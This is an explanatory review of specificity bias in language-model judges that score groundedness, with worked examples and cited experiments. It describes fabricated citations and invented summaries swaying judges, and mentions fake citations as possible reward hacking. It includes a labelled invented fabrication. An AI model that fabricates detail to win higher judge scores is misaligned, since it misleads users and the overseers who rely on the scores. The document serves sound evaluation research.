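# Specificity bias in model-graded groundedness evaluation of language model answers

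## What a groundedness judge scores

In model-graded evaluation, one language model, the judge, scores another model's answers. Developers use it on chatbots, search assistants and tools that answer questions about documents. They often ask the judge to score groundedness, the degree to which identifiable evidence supports the claims in an answer. Specificity bias is a possible fault in those scores. A judge has this bias if it scores an answer higher for its checkable detail (names, numbers, dates, sources) when the support for that detail is missing or unchecked. People worry that a precise answer with an invented source will outscore an honest "I don't know". How likely that is depends on what the developer asks the judge to score and what material the judge is given.

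### From human graders to model judges

Two good summaries of one report may share few words, so a program that grades open-ended answers by counting overlap with a reference text misses most of what matters. For a long time, the alternative was to pay people to read the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the cheaper method of using a language model as the grader its usual name and its first systematic test. When GPT-4 chose between two chatbot answers, it matched the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. That figure measures agreement about which answer people prefer, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could tell a supported claim from an invented one.

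Teams also use model judges because they cost less than human judges and are fast enough to grade a system that changes daily. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough ranges from earlier studies: 1,000 human judgements cost $1,000 or more and take days, while a model produces the same number in hours for $10 to $50.

Judges mainly use two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and returns a score. Either format can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models compared, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

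Choosing between answers and scoring them against a rubric can give very different results. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had deliberately generated the answers at three levels of quality. The attorneys' choices between answers closely matched the intended order (a mean rank correlation of 0.908), but their rubric scores barely matched it (0.150). Model graders showed the same pattern.

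Groundedness scores normally come from a rubric judge, a language model that scores an answer against written criteria. Most experiments on judges' bias toward detail have used judges that choose between two answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about groundedness scores.

### One rubric, taken apart

A rubric judge's instructions can be very short. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) print the whole prompt they used for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents and a model writes an answer from them. The prompt first tells the judge to be a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and that it will be given a question, a response, and the "cited background information" behind the response. It defines groundedness as "how well the response is supported by the content of the cited background information",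 and adds that a grounded response reflects that information accurately "without introducing unsupported claims". The judge must return "0 (bad), 1 (fair), or 2 (good)" on one line and an explanation on the next. The prompt ends with the three texts.

The definition usefully specifies that the evidence is the cited text. A judge applying this rubric should deduct marks for a statement the text lacks, even if it is true, but not for a false statement the text contains.

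The scale is weaker because only three one-word labels explain the scores, so a judge has to decide for itself whether one unsupported detail among ten good ones makes an answer fair or bad. The paper's main text even describes the scale for this task as running from 1 to 3. The mismatch probably didn't harm the results, since the researchers rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1, but it suggests that the numbers themselves mean little. The format also puts the score before the explanation, so unless the model reasons privately first, it is justifying a score it has already given.

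The human scores used as the standard also combine different kinds of labels. For the RAGTruth dataset, the researchers converted the number of passages that annotators had marked as hallucinated into a score from 0 to 2. A second dataset recorded only whether an answer contained any hallucination, and a third had four labels for how a cited text relates to an answer. A score of 1 can therefore mean a few invented phrases in one dataset and partial support in another. Judges distinguished 0 from 2 fairly easily but had more trouble distinguishing 1 from 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker judges, gave the top score to many long answers that contained ungrounded material.

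The prompt has no instruction for scoring an answer that admits ignorance or one that makes hardly any claims. Under the span-counting rule, an answer that makes no claims has no hallucinated spans, so it should score a 2.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give an exact definition of what such a rubric measures. A statement *s*, interpreted at a given time, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Their example is a chatbot's remark that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage never mentions his age, but the remark passes because a reader can work it out from his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release (November 1968),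 which the passage does give. Groundedness extends this test from one statement to a whole answer, which requires choosing how to score an answer when only some of its claims are supported. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, labels an answer grounded only if every claim that needs support has it, whereas the 0 to 2 scale gives partial credit.

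The test does not require *P* to be right. Factual accuracy is a separate property: whether the claims are true, whatever the answer cites. If a model copies a misprinted date from an encyclopedia page, its answer is grounded in that page but wrong. Conference slides by DeCLaRe Lab, a research group in Singapore, give an example of a true answer that is not fully grounded. Someone asks where Barack Obama was born, and the system retrieves three passages: his date of birth, his mother's age at the time, and his later move to Indonesia. The model answers that he was born in Hawaii on August 4, 1961, citing the passage with the date. None of the passages mentions Hawaii, so the model evidently supplied the place from its training.

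Ordinary systems also show a gap between groundedness and correctness. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams, and three people scored its answers from 0 to 2 on each measure. Over the whole test, groundedness averaged 1.632 and correctness 1.240. On the ten questions about exam deferral, every answer was fully grounded in the policy documents (2.000), but correctness averaged only 1.367. A single quality score would have hidden this difference. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) sensibly separates the two measures, using one yes-or-no prompt to compare the answer with the retrieved law and another to compare it with an annotator's reference answer.

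Citations raise two further questions: whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Suppose an answer states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain and cites a fabricated 2014 paper. The claim is still accurate, and if the developer supplied a physics textbook that includes this fact, the claim is also grounded.

Whether a cited work counts as existing depends on how closely the citation must match a real record. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated when no authoritative record matches all its essential details, including title, authors, venue and year. Read strictly, this rule would count a reference to a real paper as hallucinated if the year were wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but treats a real title paired with another work's authors as fabricated,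 because nothing matching that description exists. The second rule seems closer to what readers care about, since they can still find the paper when the year is wrong.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) separates citations to cases that do not exist from citations to real cases that do not support the lawyer's proposition. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) builds its hardest test items by changing only the page number within the correct case, so that the cited page exists but has nothing to do with the point at issue. A lookup can't catch this error, so a person or model has to read the page. Even then, the verdict depends on the reader. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers over the same cited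 answers and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%.

Citation support also differs slightly from groundedness. If an answer cites page 40 of a supplied document and the evidence is on page 41, the citation fails but the claim is still grounded. A groundedness score therefore means little unless its author specifies the evidence set.

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) raise a more basic objection in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*. They argue that "supported or unsupported" lumps together different relations between an answer and its source. They wrote a quarterly report for a fictional company, Acme, with total revenue of $847.2 million, and asked four commercial systems for Acme's revenue. One repeated the figure, another quoted it with its surrounding words, a third rounded it to "over $847 million", and the fourth reported it as "revenue", which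 assumes that the user meant total revenue. A binary check passes all four. No sentence in the report settles whether Acme is doing well, so a model asked that question has to choose what counts as doing well. Even a source as simple as "The cat sat on the mat" supports claims in different ways. "An animal sat on the mat" follows only with the background assumption that cats are animals, while "The cat is able to sit" follows by deduction from the event.

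They propose a taxonomy in which a judge would label each statement as a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, an induction, or an inference resting on extra assumptions. They have not yet supported it with an annotated dataset or an experiment, and they concede that the last category could absorb the others, because almost any inference has some tacit premise. The criticism of existing scores holds even without the taxonomy. Scoring with three values instead of two does not answer it, because a middle score could mean that half the claims lack support or that all of them rest on a shaky inference.

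### What the judge has in front of it

A judge may receive only the answer (usually with the question), it may also receive documents, or it may be able to search. According to Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, general-purpose judges usually get the user's prompt and the answer, perhaps with a rubric or a reference answer, while checks built for grounding also get the retrieved passages. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* used a language model with web search and page-fetching to re-examine 31,980 citations that an automatic lookup had failed to confirm.

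An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how seeing the retrieved passages can change a judge's verdict. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system cautiously replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an answer. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply, because one of them contradicted it by putting the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

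### Four answers to one question

In this invented example, a user asks a language model, "What share of patients left the first trial of drug D early?" The published trial report records that 31 of 220 patients left early, which is 14%. Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | Text | Accurate? | Grounded in the trial report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific and true | "About 14%. The trial report records that 31 of 220 patients left early." | Yes | Yes |
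| B, specific fabrication | "About 22%, according to Hallam and Reyes (2019), who followed 412 patients." | No, and the source does not exist | No |
| C, hedged | "I don't know the figure. The published trial report should give it, in its account of patient numbers." | Makes no attempt at the figure | Unclear |
| D, evasive | "As in most trials, some patients left early, for a variety of reasons." | Yes, trivially | Mostly, for what little it claims |

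A specific fabrication is a detailed claim or citation that the model made up. A hedged answer states its uncertainty, with or without a best guess. An evasive answer is so vague that it could hardly be wrong, without stating what is unknown. Neither answer C nor answer D gives the number, but only a reader of C learns that it is missing and where to look for it.

An ideal judge with the trial report would put A at the top and B at the bottom. It should also mark D down, though a pure groundedness rubric gives it little reason to. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem. One of their examples is a summary of a wind energy report that contains only the fully grounded statement that wind is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". They therefore added a separate check on whether the answer meets the user's request, and they count an answer that fails it as inaccurate however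 well grounded it is. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which generates test conversations for judges, also treats evasion as a separate flaw, alongside fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals.

C is the hard one. Groundedness is a property of claims, and C makes only one, that the report should give the figure. A judge could award 2, since nothing in the answer lacks support. It could award 0, since the answer contains no supported figure. It could split the difference. The 0 to 2 rubric licenses any of these, and published schemes do disagree:

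- Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, make the verdict depend on the documents. If the retrieved passages lack the figure, declining to answer is the grounded response. If they contain it, declining is an error, which they call excessive refusal and class as a type of hallucination.
- Farinas and colleagues left groundedness undefined for four hostile prompts that their chatbot's filter had blocked before it retrieved anything. By the same logic C might get no groundedness score at all.
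- The FACTS tests of factual recall have a label for answers that make no attempt, separate from correct and incorrect. C fits there comfortably, but that is a scale for accuracy.

Song and colleagues' approach seems the most defensible of these because it is based on what the model could have determined from the evidence. It also distinguishes C from the reply about the second floor, which made a checkable but false claim about its passages. But it works only if the judge has the documents.

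Without the trial report, even the ideal judge cannot reliably score A and B. Both give a percentage, a sample size and a source, and a judge with no prior information about drug D cannot determine from the text that 31 of 220 is real and that Hallam and Reyes are not. With a search tool, it might find the trial report and fail to find the 2019 paper, but a failed search is weaker evidence than it looks because any given index omits some real works. Without a search tool, the judge should answer "cannot tell" for both A and B, but the 0 to 2 scale has no such value. It must still return a number, which it can base only on how well supported each answer looks, and this gives B an advantage over C.

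## How specificity can distort a groundedness score

Answers A and B look equally well supported because they are about equally specific. Specificity is the amount of checkable detail in an answer, whether or not the detail is true. Answers C and D are much less specific.

### Specificity and its neighbours

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a claim as a constraint on which possible worlds could be the real one. "31 of 220 patients left early" fits far fewer possible worlds than "some patients left early", and declining to answer fits all of them.

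Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, quantify a similar idea. They take a claim about a person, remove the name, and count how many people the rest of the claim fits. If it fits *n* of *N* people, its information is 1 − log *n* / log *N*. The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, 20,313 of them born in London, so "born in London" scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores zero. The formula doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a false birthplace can score as high as the true one.

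Several other properties tend to increase with specificity. In each pair below, the second answer is more specific but does not have more of the related property.

| Neighbouring property | Less specific answer | More specific answer | Comparison on that property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Many of the patients in the trial left it early." | "31 of the 220 patients in the trial left early." | Ten words each |
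| Number of citations | "Some patients left early, according to the trial report." | "31 of 220 patients left early, according to the trial report." | One citation each |
| Confident tone | "Some patients definitely left early." | "I think 31 of 220 patients left early, but I'm not sure." | The vaguer answer is more confident |
| Appeal to authority | "Leading cardiologists agree that some patients left early." | "31 of 220 patients left early." | Only the vaguer answer invokes experts |

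*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines biases toward length, tone and authority separately. In one of its examples, set in a network control room, a judge with a length bias might prefer a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the short, exact command that fixes the fault.

Authority is harder to separate from specificity. The same paper's definition of authority bias includes extra credit for references that are irrelevant or fabricated. Citing an invented journal article is both an appeal to authority and a specific detail, while "leading cardiologists agree" is only an appeal to authority. If an experiment adds fake references and the score rises, either property could have caused the increase.

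Tone raises a similar problem, because a model can express doubt in two ways. It can add a hedge ("possibly 14%") or make a vaguer claim ("between 10% and 20%"). Jiang and colleagues treat both as ways of admitting more possible worlds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue for treating them separately. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits widened what a claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim firmer, for example by deleting "may". When the judges were compared at equal stability under harmless edits, widening a claim changed verdicts about 12 percentage points more often than making it firmer. A study that groups vague answers with hedged ones could therefore be averaging two different reactions.

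### More detail, less chance of being right

If an answer contains five independent details, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten such details, the chance is 35%.

Details in real answers are rarely independent, since a model that has memorized a trial report will tend to get several of its figures right together. If each of five details has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is between 50% and 90%, depending on how the errors overlap.

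The effect of specificity on a groundedness score depends on the scoring rule. If one unsupported detail fails the whole answer, as in the FACTS benchmarks, each extra detail is another chance to fail. Under partial credit, if each detail has a 90% chance of being supported, the expected share of supported details is 90% however many the answer contains.

Jiang and colleagues found the trade-off between specificity and accuracy in practice. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answer each question in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, 100 times. GPT-4o then wrote a series of increasingly vague claims, each covering more of the sampled answers. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, both on SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The researchers had adjusted the grading prompt so that a correct answer did not fail just for being less precise than the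 reference.

People often judge a claim more probable when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda as outspoken, very bright and, in her student days, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, violates the rule that P(A and B) can't exceed P(B).

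Expertise did not reliably prevent this error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants put the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group gave 0.47% to a break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because people judge probability partly by how well a description matches a mental model, and an added detail can improve the match. Their closest parallel to a fabricating language model is a lawyer who adds guesses about a motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and perhaps more persuasive, but they can only lower the probability that the whole story is true.

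This doesn't show that model judges make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit the error, and the wording greatly affected how often people made it. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of respondents made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A groundedness judge also usually compares claims that say different things, as answers B and C do, rather than a claim and the same claim with an added detail.

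Detail can also be good evidence that a speaker knows the answer. A witness who gives a car's number plate probably saw the car, because few people would invent one. This inference works only if people who know the answer give such details more often than people who don't. If a language model produces an equally plausible reference whether or not it has the relevant information, the judge can't use the reference to tell whether the model has it.

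### The argument and its weak points

The case that specificity distorts groundedness scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judges applying groundedness rubrics give credit for signs of support, such as figures and citations.
2. The judge often cannot check those signs.
3. A specific fabrication shows more of them than an honest hedged answer.
4. So the score can rank a system that fabricates above one that admits ignorance.

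Some grading instructions make the first premise true by design. According to Goren and colleagues, human and model annotators in several earlier studies of factual question answering were told to favour more specific answers. But a groundedness rubric is meant to measure support itself, and a judge that followed the Wells Fargo rubric faithfully would mark B down. Defending the premise therefore requires evidence that judges reward the signs anyway, which the rubric's wording can't provide.

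The second premise, and therefore the argument, holds only for some combinations of judge and evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that a fabricated citation looks exactly as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check. But many judges can check, and even one without documents or a search tool may recognise a famous study from its training. A result from a judge without documents may therefore not carry over to one with them.

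Against the third premise, a hedged answer can contain plenty of detail. It might name the trial report, identify the table that should hold the figure and give a rough range. Fabrication is also often a small part of an otherwise good answer, which Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call overcommitment in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. In one of their examples, the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva but does not support the year in the draft answer. When GPT-5.4 answered 2,280 prompts calling for long factual answers, 92.3% of its 11,705 claims had support. In practice, the relevant comparison may often be between a good answer with one invented date and the same answer without it, and these would show nearly the same signs of support.

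Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that the judge can produce the wrong ranking. It will do so if the credit it gives for looking supported exceeds what it deducts for suspected fabrication.

### Two systems with the same knowledge

Suppose two systems each know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one system hedges and the other fabricates. A judge scores their answers from 1 to 5, with these invented averages:

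| | Hedging system | Fabricating system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions it can answer | 4.5 (specific and true) | 4.5 (specific and true) |
| 40 questions it cannot answer | 2.5 (hedged) | 4.0 (specific fabrication) |
| Mean score | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The judge scores the true answers half a point higher than the false ones, so it distinguishes true detail from false. But if admitting ignorance is better than inventing an answer, the judge still ranks the systems in the wrong order.

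The 4.5s cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from the 40 unknown questions, where fabrications score 1.5 points more than hedges (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). Raising the judge's scores for true answers would leave the gap unchanged. The ranking is wrong whenever fabrications outscore hedges by any amount. At these scores, the hedging system would need to know 90 of the 100 answers to tie with a fabricating system that knows 60.

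A standard accuracy check could miss this. Suppose every answer receives its group's average score. A pass mark of 4.25 would then pass every correct answer and fail every fabrication and hedge, so the judge would look perfect. The systems would tie at 60% if the developer ranked them by the share of answers that pass, but the fabricating system would win if the developer used the same judge's mean scores.

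More questions would not help either, because the error always favours the same system. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar failure in a study of cooperating AI agents. The study was meant to measure falsehoods that the agents asserted, but its judge counted any incompatible statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. This mismatch varied in size with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

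### Leaving specificity out of the analysis

A simple model makes the problem easier to see:

score = *a* × accuracy + *b* × specificity + error

Here *a* is how much the score rises when an answer is correct, with specificity held fixed, and *b* is how much it rises with specificity, with accuracy held fixed. The model also includes a constant baseline, which cancels when scores are compared. It uses accuracy because people can label it, but the algebra would be the same with human judgments of groundedness.

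Now suppose a researcher has accuracy labels but no measure of specificity. The natural estimate of the effect of accuracy is the mean score of correct answers minus the mean score of incorrect ones. If the error averages out within each group, this difference equals:

*a* + *b* × (mean specificity of correct answers − mean specificity of incorrect answers)

The second term is omitted-variable bias. If the judge rewards specificity, so that *b* is positive, the estimate is too high when correct answers are more specific than incorrect ones, and too low when they are less specific.

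Which of these happens depends on how the researcher treats hedges. If specific answers in the two-system example are assigned a specificity of 1 and hedges 0, the scores fit the model exactly, with a baseline of 2.5, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5. The two systems together produce 120 correct answers, 40 fabrications and 40 hedges.

| Treatment of hedges | Mean score, correct | Mean score, incorrect | Apparent effect of accuracy |
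|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled incorrect | 4.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Set apart | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Set apart, with fabrications 20% more specific than true answers | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

If the researcher labels hedged answers incorrect, the judge's low scores for them look like error detection, and the judge appears two and a half times as sensitive to accuracy as it is.

Excluding hedged answers removes that illusion. The bias is then zero if fabrications are as specific as true answers, and negative if they are more specific. In this example, if fabrications were more than a third more specific than true answers, accuracy would appear to lower the score, even though the judge still gives credit for it. But excluding hedged answers also discards the answers that caused the wrong ranking. To find the problem, a researcher has to report separate means for correct, fabricated and hedged answers.

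Researchers can also measure the missing variable and add it to the analysis. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for length. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The researchers fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. With the length difference set to zero, the predicted win rates ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the judge scored general preference rather than groundedness, and asking for "as much detail as possible" probably changed specificity as well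 as length.

The additive model may also be wrong for some judges. A judge with the source documents might reward detail only when it finds support for it. The value of *b* would then depend on whether the detail is true, and using a single value for all answers would be misleading.

### Is specificity a confounder?

Researchers often call a nuisance variable like specificity a confounder. Strictly, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and specificity only roughly fits that definition. Whether a model knows the answer affects both how accurate and how specific its answer is, and specificity then affects the score. A researcher estimating the effect of accuracy on the score still needs to adjust for specificity, so the label is reasonable in that case.

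The term "confounder" fits specificity less well when the aim is to compare systems. The choice of system affects how specific the answers are, which in turn affects the score, so specificity is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder, but their analysis treats it as an undesirable mediator.

Adjusting for a mediator shows how the systems would compare if the mediator were equal across them. That comparison makes sense for length but is odd for specificity, because withholding an unsupported figure is part of what a groundedness score should reward. In the example above, setting specificity to 1 for every answer would raise the hedged answers from 2.5 to 4.0. Both systems would then average 4.3, and the hedging system would get no credit for withholding unsupported figures.

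"Construct-irrelevant variance", a more exact term from educational testing, means variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is supposed to measure. A mathematics test has this problem if its wordy questions lower the marks of slow readers. The term describes a fault in the score itself, so it applies whether the scores are used to compare answers or systems.

Specificity still has some relevance to groundedness, because each new detail is another claim that needs support, so adding one can change the score an answer deserves. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to add description to sentences without changing what they claimed. In 46 such cases, one annotator thought the claim had become stronger in 32, while the other two almost never did. The researchers dropped this type of edit from their test. Only the credit that comes from specificity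 bias is therefore irrelevant to groundedness.

### The case for rewarding specific answers

A user who asks for a dropout rate wants a number, so a system that supplies one may be more useful than one that recommends reading the report. Specific answers are also easier to check than answers like D, which nothing could refute. A search for Hallam and Reyes, for example, might expose answer B. A judge may therefore be right to favour detail.

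Too much caution makes claims less useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to make claims vaguer as the required confidence rose. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" first to "in the year 1994" and then to "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is probably true but useless.

Huang and colleagues tried to quantify the trade-off between specificity and support. Their measure gives 1 point for a supported detailed claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer version, 0 for leaving the claim out and −1 for any unsupported claim. With these weights, a detailed claim has a higher expected score than a vaguer one that is certain to be supported only if the detailed claim is more than 80% likely to be supported. GPT-5.4's original answers averaged 0.846. Withholding whole answers that seemed doubtful cut the average to 0.607, whereas making only the doubtful claims vaguer,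 or dropping them, raised it to 0.913.

Readers may not share those weights, so Goren and colleagues tested usefulness more directly. They compared 100 original answers with versions that were vaguer where the model had been unsure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could consult up to two web sources per pair, judged which answer would be more useful to the person asking. It preferred the vaguer version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 25.

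The result was the opposite for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models that wrote the answers. The original answer won 12 of the model's 20 pairs, and the vaguer version won only 3. In many of the 12, the two versions were about equally correct, so the vaguer one had lost detail with little gain in correctness. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but it makes sense that specificity is worth more in models that are usually right.

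The reply is right that supported detail deserves credit and that a hedge shouldn't automatically get top marks, but this doesn't justify credit for invented detail. If each answer in the two-system example counts as one claim and each hedge as an omission, Huang and colleagues' weights give the hedging system 0.60 and the fabricating system 0.20. A model can also offer a rough figure and say that it is a guess, which gives the user a starting point and a reason to check it. If a developer also wants to reward usefulness, it is safer to score it separately. Otherwise, a groundedness score of 4.0 could mean either that the evidence supports most of the answer or that the judge favored a specific figure.

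## Whether judges reward invented detail and sources

The first premise of the argument is that judges give credit for figures and citations they have not checked. Since 2024, researchers have tested this mostly by showing a judge two answers and asking which is better overall.

### Concrete answers, and summaries of text nobody supplied

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) ran six judge models on existing test sets and studied the pairs on which the judges had picked the worse answer. They guessed which biases had led to those choices and tested each guess on more examples. They identified six biases this way. They dropped other guesses, including a preference for friendly answers, because most of the models didn't show those biases.

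Two judge biases can reward invented detail. A judge with concreteness bias believes an answer more because it contains citations, numbers or technical terms. Empty reference bias can appear when a user asks for a summary but forgets to paste in the text. A weak model makes up a summary, and a judge with this bias prefers it to a good answer, which would ask for the text or admit uncertainty.

In one of the concreteness items, a user asks whether exercise is good for mental health. The better answer is simply that regular exercise can improve it. The worse one cites a 2019 study "published by the APA" on people who exercise vigorously for at least 200 minutes a week, and claims that this can "even cure it". GPT-4o chose the better answer, but GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and three models trained specifically as judges chose the worse one. Auto-J, one of those three, counted the reference as a point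 for accuracy because it "adds credibility to the claim", though Auto-J could not look up the study.

The researchers collected 80 such pairs into a test called EvalBiasBench. Except in the items on length, they kept the longer answer under twice the length of the shorter one, because a judge they had trained became less accurate beyond that ratio. They showed every pair in both orders, so the 14 concreteness pairs produced 28 trials and the 13 empty-reference pairs produced 26. Random guessing would score 50%.

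| Judge | Correct on concreteness (28 trials) | Correct on empty reference (26 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 30.8% |
| Auto-J 13B | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9% | 3.8% |
| PandaLM | 14.3% | 7.7% |

These samples are tiny. GPT-4o got 13 of the 26 empty-reference trials right, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%, even if the trials were independent, which they aren't because each pair was judged in both orders. A judge that always picked the first answer would also score 50%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o preferred invented answers. The evidence against Mixtral is much stronger, since it picked the honest answer in only one of 26 trials. Error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower, because some items came from cases that had already fooled judges and the researchers wrote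 some of the deceptive answers by hand.

Park and colleagues then tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on about 268,000 existing preference judgments. They trained a second version on the same data plus 8,504 counterexamples, in which the rejected answer read well but contained a serious error. On concreteness, the original model scored 53.6%, the first version 92.9% and the second 100%. On empty references, the scores were 61.5%, 34.6% and 92.3%. The ordinary preference data fixed most of the concreteness errors but apparently made the judge more likely to prefer made-up summaries, and adding the counterexamples reversed the second effect.

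The repair was less targeted than it looks, because GPT-4 had trouble writing wrong answers with a specified bias. The researchers instead asked it and Claude 3 Opus for answers with specified errors, and relied on the attractive style appearing without being requested. The same data did not help a reward model, a type of judge that gives each answer a single score, with empty references. Its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 46.2%, a change of only two trials.

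### Fake citations on the worse answer

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested fake sources more directly. They used 150 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo invented a web address, a quotation attributed to a famous person and a book reference. The researchers added these to the worse answer one at a time and checked whether the judge's verdict changed.

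*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen and four co-authors, found that fake references swayed human judges as well as models, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). If that is right, replacing the model with a person wouldn't remove the problem unless the person looked up the references.

A judge may also change its verdict when it simply sees the same prompt again. Ye and colleagues measured this too, but reported it separately. Lukassen and colleagues subtract it, which gives a quantity they call the excess:

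excess = share of verdicts unchanged on a repeat − share unchanged after the fake citation

Applied to Ye and colleagues' figures, the subtraction gives this:

| Judge | Unchanged on a repeat | Unchanged after a fake citation | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
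| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The repeat figures come from a larger set of 439 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the fake citations clearly affected GPT-3.5, and probably GPT-4o and Qwen2. Fake web addresses changed the fewest verdicts. GPT-4o, for example, kept 81.3% of its verdicts after a fake web address and 74.7% after a fake quotation.

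It is less clear how much of this was misplaced trust. The measure counts any changed verdict, so a judge that first chose the worse answer and then abandoned it because the citation looked fake would also count as biased. The questions included coding and role play, where a book reference is out of place and might affect a verdict for that reason alone. Lukassen and colleagues found another flaw, which could make judges look less biased than they were. The better answer always came first, so a judge that leaned toward the first answer would have looked resistant to the citation on the second.

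When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for bias in the judging material, each recognized the authority cue in 84% of cases. This suggests that warning the judge could be a simple fix. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to ignore the "presence or absence of references". That instruction makes sense for a judge deciding which of two answers is correct, but it would be a bad one for a groundedness judge, which has to check whether the references support the answer.

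### Separating citations from other detail

Park and colleagues counted citations as one kind of concrete detail. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) does the same, treating "authority bias" and "citation bias" as other names for concreteness bias, and warns that judges who ignore whether the details are correct encourage hallucination. Grouping citations with other details leaves it unclear whether the exercise answer won votes because it named the APA or because it specified 200 minutes.

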